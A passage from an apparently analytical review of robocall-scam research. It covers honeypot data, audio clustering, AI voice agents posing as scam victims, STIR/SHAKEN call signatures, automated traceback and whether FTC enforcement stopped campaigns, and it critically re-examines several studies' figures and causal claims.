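Social Security scam calls fell sharply when COVID-19 lockdowns began. The team tentatively attributes this to scammers working from offices that had to close. Tech support scams had largely moved from Windows computers to Amazon accounts, and the median sum mentioned was $399.99.

Other findings show that labels can mislead. About 42% of the Social Security calls offered help from a "disability advisor" instead of threatening arrest. Prasad and colleagues count these as scams too, but the example they print reads much like an ordinary sales call, and no one can tell from a transcript whether the advisor is genuine. Calls labelled political rose between August and November 2021 because eight large campaigns used invented or misrepresented government programmes to promote student loan relief and car warranties. Someone looking only at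 the totals might have mistaken the rise for electioneering.

### Investigators' labels and audio clusters

Human investigators also sort robocalls, usually by what the caller is offering or threatening. The FTC recordings came with 118 labels, such as "AutoWarranty", that investigators had probably assigned by hand. Prasad and colleagues ran their own method on all 1,353 recordings and found 174 clusters.

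The team used the silhouette score to compare the audio clusters with the investigators' labels. For each recording, let *a* be its average distance from the other recordings in its group and *b* its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all recordings. It approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and is negative when recordings tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. The audio clusters scored 0.67 and the investigators' labels scored −0.38. The team concluded that human labels are too inconsistent for tracking campaigns and recommended the automated method.

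However, this test strongly favours the automated method, because it measures distance with the same embeddings that HDBSCAN used to form the clusters. If two callers with different voices advertise the same fraudulent warranty, an investigator who labels both "AutoWarranty" may be right that one company is behind them, but the label's score will fall because the recordings sound different. The result shows that the labels don't track identical audio, but not that they are worse than the clusters at identifying operations.

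Which grouping is better depends on its purpose. A carrier tracing a call needs to know which other calls played the same recording, while a consumer agency may want the total number of warranty scam calls. AI companies face the same choice when they group users' conversations by topic.

### Calls worded afresh each time

All of these methods rely on robocallers reusing their audio. In 2020, Prasad and colleagues could reasonably assume that making a substantially different recording for each call was too expensive. LLMs and synthetic voices have made it cheap. If a robocaller used new wording and a new voice for every call, the recordings would probably no longer form a dense cluster, and HDBSCAN would discard them as outliers. The honeypot's call total would still include them, but every later step of the analysis would omit the campaign.

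Smaller variations could instead split one campaign into several. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this can already happen when robocallers insert the recipient's name into a message. The campaign count could then rise because messages vary more, even if the number of operations stays the same.

The problem may show up in data from Rraptor, a commercial honeypot that plays prompts to keep callers talking. The 2024 method grouped only 31% of Rraptor's usable recordings, compared with 61% of those from the university honeypot. Conversations vary more than recorded messages, which may explain part of the gap. But Rraptor's data covered less than five months, so the same message also had less time to recur.

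No one appears to have published a direct test with reworded robocalls. It would be fairly simple to rewrite the scripts in the FTC recordings with an LLM, generate audio of them in various synthetic voices, and check how many of the calls the software still groups together. Reworded calls in the same voice might still end up in one cluster, because WavLM's embeddings reflect the speaker's voice as well as the words.

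Comparing transcripts would help if only the voice changed, but probably not if the wording changed. Prasad and colleagues matched campaigns between honeypots by requiring a Jaccard similarity of at least 90%. This is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured it for emails that LLMs had written to the same person and found averages of 20% to 23%. At 20%, two messages with 60 distinct words each would share only 20, while the 90% threshold would require 57. These emails drew on details from social media, so they probably varied more than a robocaller's sales pitch would need to, but they fell so far below the threshold that word matching still looks unpromising.

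Software can also compare meaning. *PsyScam* (2025) found that LLM-written scam messages often kept the intended persuasion technique while changing the phrasing, so a comparison of script structure might still recognise them. But unrelated criminals use the same techniques. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) grouped consumers' scam reports by meaning and, after people and an LLM merged overlapping topics, produced 18 scenarios. Each is a type of scam that could include hundreds of campaigns. An LLM may not sort messages into useful groups either. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), which analysed suspicious texts reported by British phone users, GPT-4o initially put almost half the scam messages under "Others".

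Details that a scammer can't easily reword may be more useful. A callback number, which the message gives for the victim to call, has to work, whereas the displayed caller ID can be fake. Prasad and colleagues extracted 3,225 callback numbers and found 881 in more than one campaign. One number appeared in calls about both health insurance and car warranties. In their 2024 study, 17,447 campaigns shared 6,010 callback numbers, so treating campaigns with a common number as one would cut the count by about two-thirds. That might wrongly merge separate robocallers who send victims to the same call centre. Scammers can also replace these numbers, and more than half of the 6,010 were in use for less than a day.

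Websites can provide similar links. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, found the same homepage template on 42 of 218 scam websites. Bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets should work too, because scammers need a way to receive money, but robocalls rarely reveal them at the start. Only seven of SnorCall's 1,304 Social Security campaigns even mentioned a sum of money. A honeypot would usually have to keep the conversation going to get the payment details.

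Altwlkany and colleagues came closest to testing whether callers can be grouped without using the wording of their calls. They linked two caller IDs if both had called the same honeypot number within 24 hours, and gave more weight to pairs that shared several targets. They then used text embeddings to check whether linked callers said similar things, with a maximum similarity score of 1. US callers in the same group averaged 0.73, compared with 0.52 for callers in different groups. Outside the United States, the averages were 0.63 and 0.48.

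This is good evidence that timing and shared targets contain information about campaigns, although the sample was not one of calls worded by LLMs. The groups are imprecise, because two unrelated robocallers may call the same line on the same day. A robocaller who changes caller ID for every call and dials each honeypot number only once would leave no links between their calls.

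## Honeypots that hold a conversation with the caller

Some robocallers' software plays a short opening, waits for a reply and hangs up if nobody speaks. A passive honeypot, which plays "Hello" and then stays silent, records only the opening, so its operator doesn't learn what the caller wanted. In their 2024 study, Prasad and colleagues compare the software's behavior to cloaking, in which a phishing website hides its real content from visitors who might be investigators.

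A robocaller who wants to pass interested people to a salesperson would hang up on silence even if no honeypots existed. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) explain in *FEND*, a study of calls placed by AI agents, that call centres have long used answering-machine detection so that employees don't waste time on voicemail. The comparison suggests that robocallers are avoiding researchers, and Prasad and colleagues write in their public summary that robocallers have adapted to honeypots, but screening out voicemail is a more ordinary explanation.

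Calls in which the caller waits for a reply may be getting more common. In the 2020 study, 37% of recordings contained enough speech to analyse, compared with 25.5% over the five years to May 2024. This drop is indirect evidence, since callers can stay silent for other reasons.

### From Lenny to Rraptor

Scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste scammers' time, used talking bots well before LLMs. The best known is Lenny, a phone bot that follows a script of recorded replies. *Send to which account?* (2025), an evaluation of an LLM that answers scam emails, describes Lenny's clips as repetitive.

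Rraptor, the commercial honeypot that plays recorded prompts to its callers, uses a similar method for research. Prasad and colleagues compared it with their own passive honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, in the first five months of 2024:

| | Robocall Observatory | Rraptor |
|---|---|---|
| Response to callers | Rejects some calls, answers others with "Hello" | Answers every call and plays prompts |
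| Recording limit | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Calls received in 143 days | 344,344 | 948,775 |
| Calls with more than 10% audio | 42% | 66.8% |
| Campaigns active in 2024 | 1,621 | 15,084 |
| Campaigns with a callback number | 356 | 2,519 |
| Different callback numbers | 247 | 2,325 |

Prasad and colleagues conclude that an interactive honeypot such as Rraptor captures more usable audio and nearly ten times as many callback numbers. The conclusion about audio is reasonable, but the improvement is smaller than the table suggests. Only 36.3% of Rraptor's calls also met the study's five-second minimum for speech, compared with 25.5% of the Observatory's over five years. They do not say whether the audio measurement excluded Rraptor's own prompts.

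The difference in callback numbers is much weaker evidence that conversation helps. Rraptor had 9.4 times as many callback numbers as the Observatory, but it also had 9.3 times as many campaigns. Only 17% of its campaigns included a callback number, compared with 22% of the Observatory's. Perhaps some callers who got a reply from Rraptor tried to transfer the "victim" to a salesperson and had no need to leave a number.

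Rraptor probably found more campaigns largely because it answered more calls. The Observatory answered about 23% of its calls over five years. If it answered the same share in 2024, it answered about 79,000 calls, and Rraptor answered 12 times as many. That could explain the whole difference. Talking with callers may still have helped, though these totals can't show how much, because callback numbers start to repeat as calls accumulate, so the number of different ones usually grows more slowly than the number of calls.

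Other differences between the honeypots also make the comparison harder. They used different phone numbers, so they may have attracted different callers. Rraptor's extra 30 seconds also gave it more time to record a callback number near the end of a message. A fairer test would use one honeypot, answer every call, and randomly assign callers to hear either prompts or only "Hello".

### Detecting robocalls that wait for a reply

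Prasad and colleagues had better evidence that some callers behave differently when someone responds. They compared transcripts from the two honeypots using two similarity measures, which treat an interrupted script differently.

The first was Jaccard similarity, which is high only if the transcripts match as a whole. The second was the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both transcripts in the same order, even with other words in between. It can match a complete script to one that breaks off early.

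Suppose a robocaller's opening has 20 words, and another 60 follow if someone replies. The Observatory records only the opening, while Rraptor records all 80 words. If no word repeats, the Jaccard similarity is 20/80, or 25%, far below the study's threshold of 90%. The longest common subsequence is the 20-word opening, which is 100% of the shorter transcript. The paper does not state which transcript's length it divides by, but the method could find such pairs only by using the shorter one.

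| Share of clustered calls also found at the other honeypot | Jaccard | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rraptor's calls | 18.2% | 33.2% |
| Robocall Observatory's calls | 16.6% | 20.7% |

The second measure matched an additional 15% of Rraptor's clustered calls. Prasad and colleagues interpret these as calls from campaigns that start with the same script at both honeypots but continue only if they get a response. One author checked more than 100 matches by hand to make sure the threshold was strict enough.

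However, the method detects scripts that end early at the Observatory, whatever the reason. An 80-second recorded message would fit within Rraptor's limit but not the Observatory's, so it could look interactive even if the robocaller never waited for a reply. This probably affects only a minority of calls, because the average transcript has 70 words, or about half a minute of speech.

The 15% also doesn't measure how common interactive robocalls are, because it leaves out campaigns that called only Rraptor and campaigns whose software said nothing to the Observatory before hanging up. About two-thirds of Rraptor's clustered calls had no match under either measure, and some of those could be interactive too.

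### An AI agent as the victim

Recorded prompts can keep a scripted call going, but they will soon fail if a live scammer asks which bank the victim uses. An LLM with a synthetic voice can make up a suitable answer. In August 2026, Gan and colleagues described a honeypot in which an AI voice agent plays an invented victim. It took part in 10,211 calls over 54 days, totaling 913 hours, or about 5.4 minutes per call. The Observatory, by comparison, stops recording after one minute. A longer call gives the scammer time to get past the opening story and ask for something.

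Gan and colleagues attracted these calls by seeding leads, the contact details of invented people. The honeypot averaged 189 calls a day, but the call rate on a seeded line does not apply to the public.

The team also ran a randomised experiment on 1,823 calls, varying the victim's apparent age. Conversations had about 15% more turns for each additional decade of apparent age, where a turn is what one speaker says before the other replies. If the effect compounds evenly, a conversation with a victim who seemed to be 70 would have about 75% more turns than one with a victim who seemed to be 30. Apparent age made no difference to what the callers requested.

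Randomising the victim's age makes it possible to infer cause and effect. In recordings of real victims, older people might be on different calling lists, answer at different times of day or receive different types of scam, and any of these could make their calls longer. In the experiment, each scammer was as likely to reach a younger-sounding victim as an older-sounding one, so on average the calls differed only in the victim's apparent age and whatever came with it. A difference too large to be chance must therefore come from the invented victim.

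This may not mean that scammers were more patient with older victims. An LLM playing a 75-year-old might ask the caller to repeat things or misunderstand instructions more often, which would add turns even if the scammer treated everyone alike. To test these explanations, researchers could script the same replies for every simulated victim and change only the voice and stated age. They could also count how often the scammer, rather than the agent, ended the call.

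The finding about requests suggests that scammers follow much the same script whoever answers, although an experiment of this size could miss a small difference or a change in rare requests. If the finding holds up, researchers could compare callers' requests across honeypots whose invented victims differ in age. They should be more careful about comparing conversation lengths.

The experiment also does not show whether scammers seek out older people. Gan and colleagues measured what happens after someone answers, and the leads they planted had already determined which scammers would call.

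### How the honeypot affects the conversation

A talking honeypot helps produce the conversation that researchers study, whereas a passive one has little influence on a caller beyond answering or rejecting the call. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), which examined 341 transcripts totalling 90 hours, cautions that scambaiters are not true victims and probably don't show many of the behaviours a victim would. The study aimed to help build AI victims, and a bot trained on these calls could pick up the scambaiters' habits.

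Commercial systems have another reason to behave unlike real victims. The Australian company Apate runs AI personas that agree to everything a scammer asks, then claim to have lost their bank card or ask for the instructions again. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* reports that they have held 2.5 million conversations, which took up 17 years in total. That averages about 3.6 minutes per conversation. Long calls help Apate's customers by keeping scammers busy, but they are weak evidence of how long it takes to defraud a real person.

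Stalling affects other information less. If a scammer gives the bot a bank account for a payment, a callback number or a website, investigators can check it however odd the conversation was. Interactive honeypots are therefore better suited to collecting such details than to measuring how victims and scammers normally behave.

### Which scammers end up in the data

Seeding selects for scammers who look for victims where researchers have planted leads. Researchers select again if they can't follow up every contact. Chatterbox, a University of California San Diego system that uses LLMs to chat with online scammers under human oversight, attracted 4,725 scammer accounts in seven weeks. The researchers held conversations with 568 of them (12%), lasting 7.8 days on average, according to Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work*. Their findings about how these frauds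 develop come from that 12%.

A scam detector that works well on one honeypot's conversations may not work on another's. Eder (2025), in *Honeypot LLM*, had GPT-4o pose as a potential victim on Instagram, Telegram and email. Classifiers trained on these conversations also recognised scams in an older scambaiting collection, but classifiers trained on the older collection did poorly on Eder's. This could reflect changes in scams over time as well as differences in the platforms or the supposed victims.

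Carriers can get calls without seeding any leads. The Australian carrier TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to Apate's bots, according to the Chinese technology columnist 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) in *有人做了35万个AI，只为了反过来骗骗子* ("Someone made 350,000 AIs just to scam the scammers"). These callers were presumably trying to reach TPG's customers, so the bots may talk to scammers who never dial unused numbers. But TPG diverts only calls it already considers suspicious, so the bots' records will miss scammers whose calls look normal to the carrier.

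### Whether callers can recognise an AI victim

An AI victim has to stay believable for a whole call. Some participants in *Beyond the Prank* (2026), an interview study of people who bait tech support scammers, stressed that automated victims need varied voices and personas that suit the scam. Scammers could become suspicious if several victims had the same voice or a victim's story didn't fit the scam.

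Callers could also analyse the voice. Kumar and colleagues at the voice AI company Observe.AI studied 1,000 randomly sampled calls that its agents had placed. A person answered 48.1% of them and an AI system answered 6.9%. Most of these systems seem to have been assistants that screen calls from unknown numbers. The researchers trained a classifier on the timing of the first thing the answering party said, such as the gaps between words. When given a random pair of one AI and one human, it scored the AI higher about 95% of the time, because people pause to think and breathe while synthetic speech continues without those pauses.

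Their complete system also uses the transcript and listens for voicemail beeps. Within 20 seconds, it recognised 34 of 35 AI systems as automated, though it mistook 18 of them for voicemail. It wrongly classified 7 of 241 people as automated. A scammer who used something similar could avoid most AI systems while losing few real victims.

A honeypot built to pass as human would probably be harder to recognise than the AI systems in the study. Those appeared to come from a single call-screening product, and an assistant that announces itself doesn't need to imitate a person's pauses. The timing test also needed at least four words, and only 62 of the 481 people said that many in their first turn. A honeypot's designer could try to evade the test by adding pauses or having the agent open with a single word.

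A short opening would also help with older detection software. Kumar and colleagues tested the answering-machine detector in Asterisk, an open-source telephone system. The detector is designed for people who say little more than "Hello?", and with its standard settings it classified 65.8% of real people in a public test set as machines. This supports Altwlkany and colleagues' suspicion that their honeypot's long spoken warning led robocallers' software to hang up.

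If scammers learn to avoid AI victims, an interactive honeypot will record fewer long conversations even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Researchers could check for this by also running passive lines with similar phone numbers, seeded in the same way. If the passive lines still receive as many calls while conversations with the AI get shorter, scammers have probably changed how they treat the AI, not how often they call.

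Scammers may also use AI for their side of the conversation. Merve Sahin (2018), a co-author of a study of Lenny, predicted that the future of voice spam would be "chatbots talking to each other". *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored what happens when the attacker's replies are automated too. The length of a conversation would probably then reveal less about the scammer's interest. A human who spends an hour with a supposed victim gives up the chance to call other people, but an AI agent can hold many conversations at once, and Kumar and colleagues point out that an AI caller gives up little by talking for longer. Gan and colleagues' count of turns would therefore be harder to interpret as a sign of how much effort a scammer thinks a victim is worth.

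## Carrier records, call signatures and traceback

A honeypot's operator may not learn where a call came from even after an hour of conversation, but carriers can find out from their call detail records. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for tracing calls automatically, treats a record as six items: the calling number, the number dialled, the time the call arrived, the previous carrier, the carrier making the record and the next carrier. Carriers need these details for billing, since each one charges the carrier that sent it the call. Only the originating carrier can link the call to a customer.

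Carrier records cover ordinary calls as well as unwanted ones, so they could in principle supply the denominator that honeypots lack, but they are scattered among thousands of companies. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a set of draft rules, counts 10,872 voice providers in the agency's robocall database. Adei and colleagues found no reliable figure for total US call volume, so they assumed 10,000 calls per second, or about 860 million a day, and admit that the choice is arbitrary. Adding up all the carriers' records would overcount calls, because a call that crosses five carriers leaves five records.

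Researchers also have trouble getting the records, which US privacy law protects. Adei and colleagues had to simulate theirs. Altwlkany and colleagues published their honeypot's records, but these include almost no ordinary calls.

### How carriers sign a call

The call signatures that US carriers have had to use since 2021 belong to a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which Canada also requires. It works as follows:

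1. The originating carrier chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, which states how much it knows about the caller and the number.
2. It puts the calling number and the level into a digital token and signs the token with its private key. The token travels in the SIP message that sets up the call, with a link to the carrier's certificate.
3. Intermediate carriers pass the token along.
4. The terminating carrier uses the certificate to check the signature. It can then take the result into account when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

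| Level | Does the signing carrier know the customer? | Does it vouch for the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | No |

A US gateway carrier signs calls from abroad when they enter the country, typically at level C. An industry body, STI-GA, decides which carriers may sign calls. It reports that in 2025 it removed and added many authorised carriers in response to FCC orders (STI-GA, 2026).

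The token can travel only in a SIP message. If any part of the route uses older, non-internet equipment, the call permanently loses its token there. A later carrier may sign the call again, but only at level C, because it did not originate the call.

Even a valid signature at level A means only that a carrier knows its customer and believes the customer is allowed to use the number. A fraudster who rents a number under an ordinary contract can therefore get a correct A.

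Other robocalls get an A they shouldn't. Under the technical standard, each carrier decides what counts as a right to use a number, and the FCC believes some interpret this too broadly. It found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given a customer's calls an A simply because the customer certified its right to the numbers. Fraudsters can also use SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile SIM cards, so that the calls start inside a trusted carrier's network and receive an A. TNS, which sells call analytics to carriers, concedes that the system does not necessarily verify whether an attestation is legitimate.

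### Robocalls with signatures

Prasad and colleagues began storing signatures at the Robocall Observatory, their passive honeypot, in November 2021. Carriers had signed about 60% of its calls that month and about 80% by May 2024. Level A was the most common, both there and at the interactive honeypot Rraptor:

| | Observatory, Nov 2021–May 2024 | Observatory, 2024 only | Rraptor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
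| Level A | 30.4% | 51.2% | 44.3% |
| Level B | 21.6% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Level C | 9.5% | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Unsigned | 38.5% | 20.7% | 18.4% |

Prasad and colleagues describe a steady increase in the share of calls that carriers signed, but their totals suggest that the increase came late. Subtracting the 2024 calls from the total for the whole period leaves about 2.9 million earlier calls, of which carriers had signed roughly 59%. The average signed share before 2024 was therefore no higher than the share at the start of the period. Calls signed at level A rose from about 28% of calls before 2024 to 51% in 2024.

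The researchers conclude that robocallers have adapted to the system. The growth in level A signatures fits this, since Adei and colleagues also report that robocallers now use legitimate numbers for very short periods. But carriers were still introducing signatures during these years, so the signed share could have risen even if robocallers had changed nothing. Separating the two explanations would require data on the signed share of ordinary calls over similar routes.

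Industry figures for all calls are a poor baseline for the Observatory's robocalls. Adei and colleagues cite an estimate that carriers had signed less than half of US voice traffic in October 2023, which makes robocalls look unusually well signed by comparison. But the Observatory uses internet phone lines, so its calls probably lose fewer signatures in transit than calls to old landlines do.

### Vendors' figures for 2025 and 2026

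More recent data come from two companies that sell services to carriers. TransNexus, which makes call-signing and robocall-blocking software, publishes monthly figures on the calls that hundreds of its customers receive. The table draws on TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* and the editions for February, April, July and August 2026. The table's last column covers the ten carriers whose signed calls include the highest percentage of robocalls.

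| Month | Calls that arrive signed | Level A share of calls signed by the ten carriers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 89.4% |
| February 2026 | 44.5% | 83.7% |
| April 2026 | 42.3% | 63.8% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 98.6% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 71% |

The signed share of calls rose by almost 17 percentage points in 11 months, including 5.5 points in July. TransNexus gives no reason for the July jump. A few large carriers may have replaced old equipment, or the mix of TransNexus's customers may have changed. In April the share had fallen even though more carriers were authorised to sign, which the company attributed to calls losing their signatures when they passed through older equipment.

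The last column swings too much to show a trend. It covers only ten carriers, and which ten can change from month to month. TransNexus also ranks carriers by percentage, so a tiny carrier that signs almost nothing but robocalls could make the list ahead of one that signs far more robocalls.

A call's attestation level still gives some indication of its risk. In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6% of level A calls, 3.8% of level B calls and 7.8% of level C calls as robocalls. But level A calls are so numerous that they accounted for about 39% of the robocalls with a known level, behind level C with 45%, and a carrier that trusted every level A call would let that 39% through.

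These percentages depend on how the software identifies robocalls. The FCC notes that carriers feed attestation levels into their analytics. If TransNexus does this too, its software will tend to label fewer level A calls as robocalls partly because it rates those calls as safer.

The other vendor, TNS (2026), separates large carriers from small ones. It reports that 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in 2025, the same share that TNS (2024) reported for 2023. Of the signed traffic in 2025, 93% was at level A. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of traffic was signed. TNS attributes the gap to small carriers being slow to replace old networks, which it says allows robocallers to hide among them.

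Both companies report data from their own networks, which outsiders can't check, and both have something to sell. The month before it published these figures, TNS launched a service to help smaller carriers modernise. The gap is probably real, because old equipment removes signatures, but its measured size depends on which carriers TNS can observe.

The share of calls that are signed may soon become a less useful measure, because the FCC has proposed forbidding carriers to accept unsigned SIP calls. If it adopts the rule, nearly all robocalls that travel over the internet will be signed, and researchers will learn more from who signed a call than from whether it was signed.

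### Tracing a call by hand

A signature at level A or B already identifies the originating carrier. For other calls, investigators need a traceback. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the FCC appointed under a 2019 law, selects suspicious calls from honeypots, consumer reports and other sources. It gives the terminating carrier the two phone numbers and the time of the call, then works backwards until it reaches the originating carrier or one that won't answer.

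According to Adei and colleagues, tracing one call before 2019 could take months and several subpoenas. Carriers must now respond within 24 hours, but this limit applies to each carrier separately, so tracing a call that crossed five carriers could still take five days if they all used the full time.

The ITG completes about 300 tracebacks a month. In 11 months of 2022 it completed fewer than 3,000, while Americans received an estimated several hundred million illegal robocalls a year. Even at 200 million a year, the ITG traced at most one call in 60,000.

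Traceback files can't show what share of all calls is fraudulent, because investigators pick calls that look illegal and important. The records that the FCC publishes give only a reference number, the date of the traceback, a carrier and that carrier's role, according to the telecoms news site Commsrisk. They don't include the carrier's total traffic, so readers can't tell whether a carrier with 50 tracebacks is unusually careless or just unusually large.

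Tracebacks can still help investigators decide where to look. ZipDX, which supplied data for Prasad and colleagues' 2024 study, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the unlawful calls it had analysed. If that is roughly right, investigators can find most of the important carriers with a few hundred well-chosen tracebacks, without measuring how many calls each carrier handles.

A traceback leads to a carrier and its customer's account, but these may not identify the software that placed the call. For calls by AI agents, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical telephone service that links each call detail record to an ID for the agent.

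### Automating traceback with Jäger

Adei and colleagues designed Jäger to trace a call in seconds. Carriers would send their records to a central database, so investigators would no longer have to question each carrier in turn. An ordinary central database would reveal who calls whom and which carriers do business together.

Simply scrambling the phone numbers with a public hash function wouldn't solve the problem. Anyone with a copy of the database could guess two numbers and a time, hash them and see whether the result was there. Jäger instead divides the work between a record store, which holds the encrypted records, and a traceback authority, which controls access to them:

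1. For each call, the carrier obtains a label, *F*ₖ(calling number, number dialled, time), where *k* is the authority's secret key. They compute it with an oblivious pseudorandom function, a protocol in which the carrier learns only the label and the authority learns nothing about the call.
2. The carrier encrypts the names of the previous carrier, itself and the next carrier. It uses witness encryption, which here means that a reader must have both the call's details and the authority's signature on the label to decrypt the names.
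3. The carrier sends the result to the record store, which files it under a hash of the label. The carrier also attaches a group signature, which proves that a registered carrier sent the record without showing which one. The authority can reveal the sender if a record turns out to be false.
4. To trace a call, a carrier that knows its details asks the authority for the labels and signatures, retrieves the matching records and decrypts them. Each carrier logs a slightly different time, so the search covers a range. Allowing 10 seconds either way in one-second steps requires 21 labels.
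5. Software joins the records into a route and flags any that contradict each other.

Each record names three carriers, so the second carrier's record identifies the originating carrier even if the originator refuses to take part. The privacy guarantees assume that the record store and the authority don't collude. Both must also limit how many requests they accept, or a dishonest carrier could make many guesses.

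In tests of a prototype, preparing one record took about 4 milliseconds. At 10,000 calls per second and five records per call, all US carriers together would need 208 virtual processors, which is very little for an entire industry. Adei and colleagues estimate that the record store would need another 257 processors and that its data would grow by 1.5 terabytes a day, at a cost of about $100.

The record store's figures seem too low because they match 10,000 records per second, while five records per call would produce 50,000. At that rate, the store would need nearly 1,300 processors and about 8 terabytes a day, unless it saved time by inserting records in batches. Even so, computing costs would be unlikely to prevent a national system.

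A traceback took an estimated 0.75 seconds of computing time, excluding network delays and any human review of requests. That rate would allow almost 3.5 million tracebacks a month.

Jäger could also work before every carrier joined. Adei and colleagues simulated robocalls from the smallest 10% of carriers and found that investigators could trace 27% of the calls if only the largest 2% of carriers submitted records, and 55% if the largest 10% did. These results depend on an invented network of carriers and customers, and the researchers acknowledge that the results could be off by a factor of ten.

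The Observatory receives about 160,000 calls a month, over 500 times as many as the ITG can trace. Adei and colleagues suggest automatically approving honeypots' requests about their own calls. Researchers could then use Jäger to find the origin of nearly every call to a honeypot, instead of relying on the few that investigators choose. Jäger would not provide a denominator, because its designers deliberately prevented bulk analysis of its records.

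### Testing the effect of Project Point of No Entry

Prasad and colleagues linked traceback files to honeypot recordings using calls for which the FTC had published both the route and the audio. Under Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 enforcement actions against gateway carriers, which bring foreign calls into the United States. The FTC recordings the team had compared with investigators' labels are all of calls traced for these actions between December 2020 and October 2023.

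The researchers searched the Observatory's data for the same messages and found them in 19,735 calls. That is 5.5% of the calls their software had grouped into campaigns, which is a large share for 31 actions, but only 0.9% of all answered calls.

Linking the sources also showed how robocallers spread their calls across carriers. The average targeted campaign used 1.62 carriers to get its calls onto the network. One campaign that threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes used ten, so it would still have had nine if one carrier had blocked it.

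The Observatory recorded 96 of these 101 campaigns before investigators traced them, by an average of 387 days. That average excludes the other five. The Observatory's recordings also began almost 21 months before the earliest recording in the FTC's files, so it was likely to come first for any long-running campaign. However, the 387 days are counted only up to the traced call, and the FTC acted later still. The figure is good evidence that honeypots could provide earlier warnings, but not that those warnings would typically come a year earlier.

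The study's most striking result is that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped after enforcement. Prasad and colleagues write in their discussion that the actions "ended virtually all relevant campaign activity". This is a causal claim, and the study had no control group to support it. A rough one can be made from the campaigns that the FTC did not target:

| | Targeted | Not targeted |
|---|---|---|
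| Campaigns recorded by the Observatory, 2019–2024 | 1,925 | 41,897 |
| Still active in 2024 | 8 | 1,613 |
| Not seen in 2024 | 99.6% | 96.2% |

Most campaigns disappear anyway. Targeted ones were about nine times less likely to be active in 2024, but this gap may overstate the effect of targeting. The untargeted group includes campaigns that began in 2024, after the last traced call, so they could not have appeared in the FTC's files. If about 90% of the 1,613 were new, older untargeted campaigns would have disappeared just as often as targeted ones. Prasad and colleagues do not report how many were new, but such a high share is plausible because more than half of callback numbers last less than a day.

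The 1,925 groups of recordings correspond to only 101 targeted campaigns in the FTC's files, or about 19 groups per campaign. If the eight surviving groups belonged to eight different campaigns, 92% of the campaigns would have stopped, not 99%.

"Stopped" means only that the Observatory no longer recorded the same message. Rraptor, which answered far more calls in 2024, recorded 94 groups that matched targeted campaigns. A robocaller who switched recordings would also seem to have stopped, even if they kept calling through the same carrier.

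Enforcement may well have worked, because cutting off a gateway carrier removes a route into the country, and a campaign that depends on that carrier must at least find another. The data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a large one.

A better test would compare each targeted campaign's calls in the weeks before and after one of the 31 actions with those of untargeted campaigns of similar age, size and subject. If calls fell sharply only in the targeted group, and at a different time for each action, natural turnover would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also use call signatures to check whether the targeted carriers' robocalls had moved to other carriers. The Observatory has stored the necessary signatures since November 2021, although calls that arrived unsigned would still require tracebacks.

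## What different data sources agree and disagree on

In their 2024 study, Prasad and colleagues compared five sources, including the Robocall Observatory's recordings and the FTC's enforcement files. Each source misses many calls, but sources with different gaps are less likely to share an error.

| Source | Contents | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall Observatory | Calls to a passive honeypot | 10,056,650 calls | April 2019–May 2024 |
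| Rraptor | Calls to an interactive honeypot | 948,775 calls | January–May 2024 |
| FTC Do Not Call complaints | Consumers' reports of unwanted calls | 13,707,524 reports | February 2020–May 2024 |
| IRS scam feed | Caller IDs linked to tax scams | 668,991 reports | November 2012–February 2023 |
| Project Point of No Entry | Traced calls in enforcement files | 1,353 recordings | December 2020–October 2023 |

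The Anti-Phishing Working Group, whose members share data on fraud, ran the IRS feed to track callers who impersonate the US tax agency. Neither the feed nor the complaints include audio, so caller ID is the main way to link all five sources.

### Signatures and languages

In early 2024, Rraptor received nearly three times as many calls a day as the Observatory, but carriers had signed similar shares of them, 82% at Rraptor and 79% at the Observatory. Among the calls that the researchers grouped into campaigns, English accounted for 96.9% at Rraptor and 94.8% at the Observatory, followed by Spanish and Chinese at both. Prasad and colleagues conclude that large, long-running honeypots can reliably measure such broad features of robocalls.

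This is reasonable for the signed share, but the evidence is limited. Both honeypots run on unused US numbers, so they could miss the same calls, and even a honeypot that missed most scams would probably record mainly English. Prasad and colleagues also count an industry report as a third source that agrees, because it found that 80% of robocalls had signatures at level A, the highest level. But the honeypots' figures for level A were only 51% and 44%.

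### Overlap between caller IDs

The sources have few caller IDs in common:

| Sources | Days compared | Different numbers in each | Numbers in both | Shared portion of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, Rraptor | 143 | 151,937 and 544,129 | 15,692 | 10.3% and 2.9% |
| Rraptor, FTC complaints | 143 | 544,129 and 281,582 | 21,225 | 3.9% and 7.5% |
| Observatory, FTC complaints | 1,560 | 3,001,945 and 6,885,768 | 306,224 | 10.2% and 4.4% |
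| Observatory, IRS feed | 1,415 | 3,143,974 and 262,931 | 9,190 | 0.3% and 3.5% |
| FTC complaints, IRS feed | 1,096 | 5,764,999 and 92,281 | 33,749 | 0.6% and 36.6% |

The IRS feed and the FTC complaints overlap the most. Both consist of reports, so they may come from the same kinds of victims. A large overlap can therefore mean that two sources collect data in similar ways, not that either one is nearly complete.

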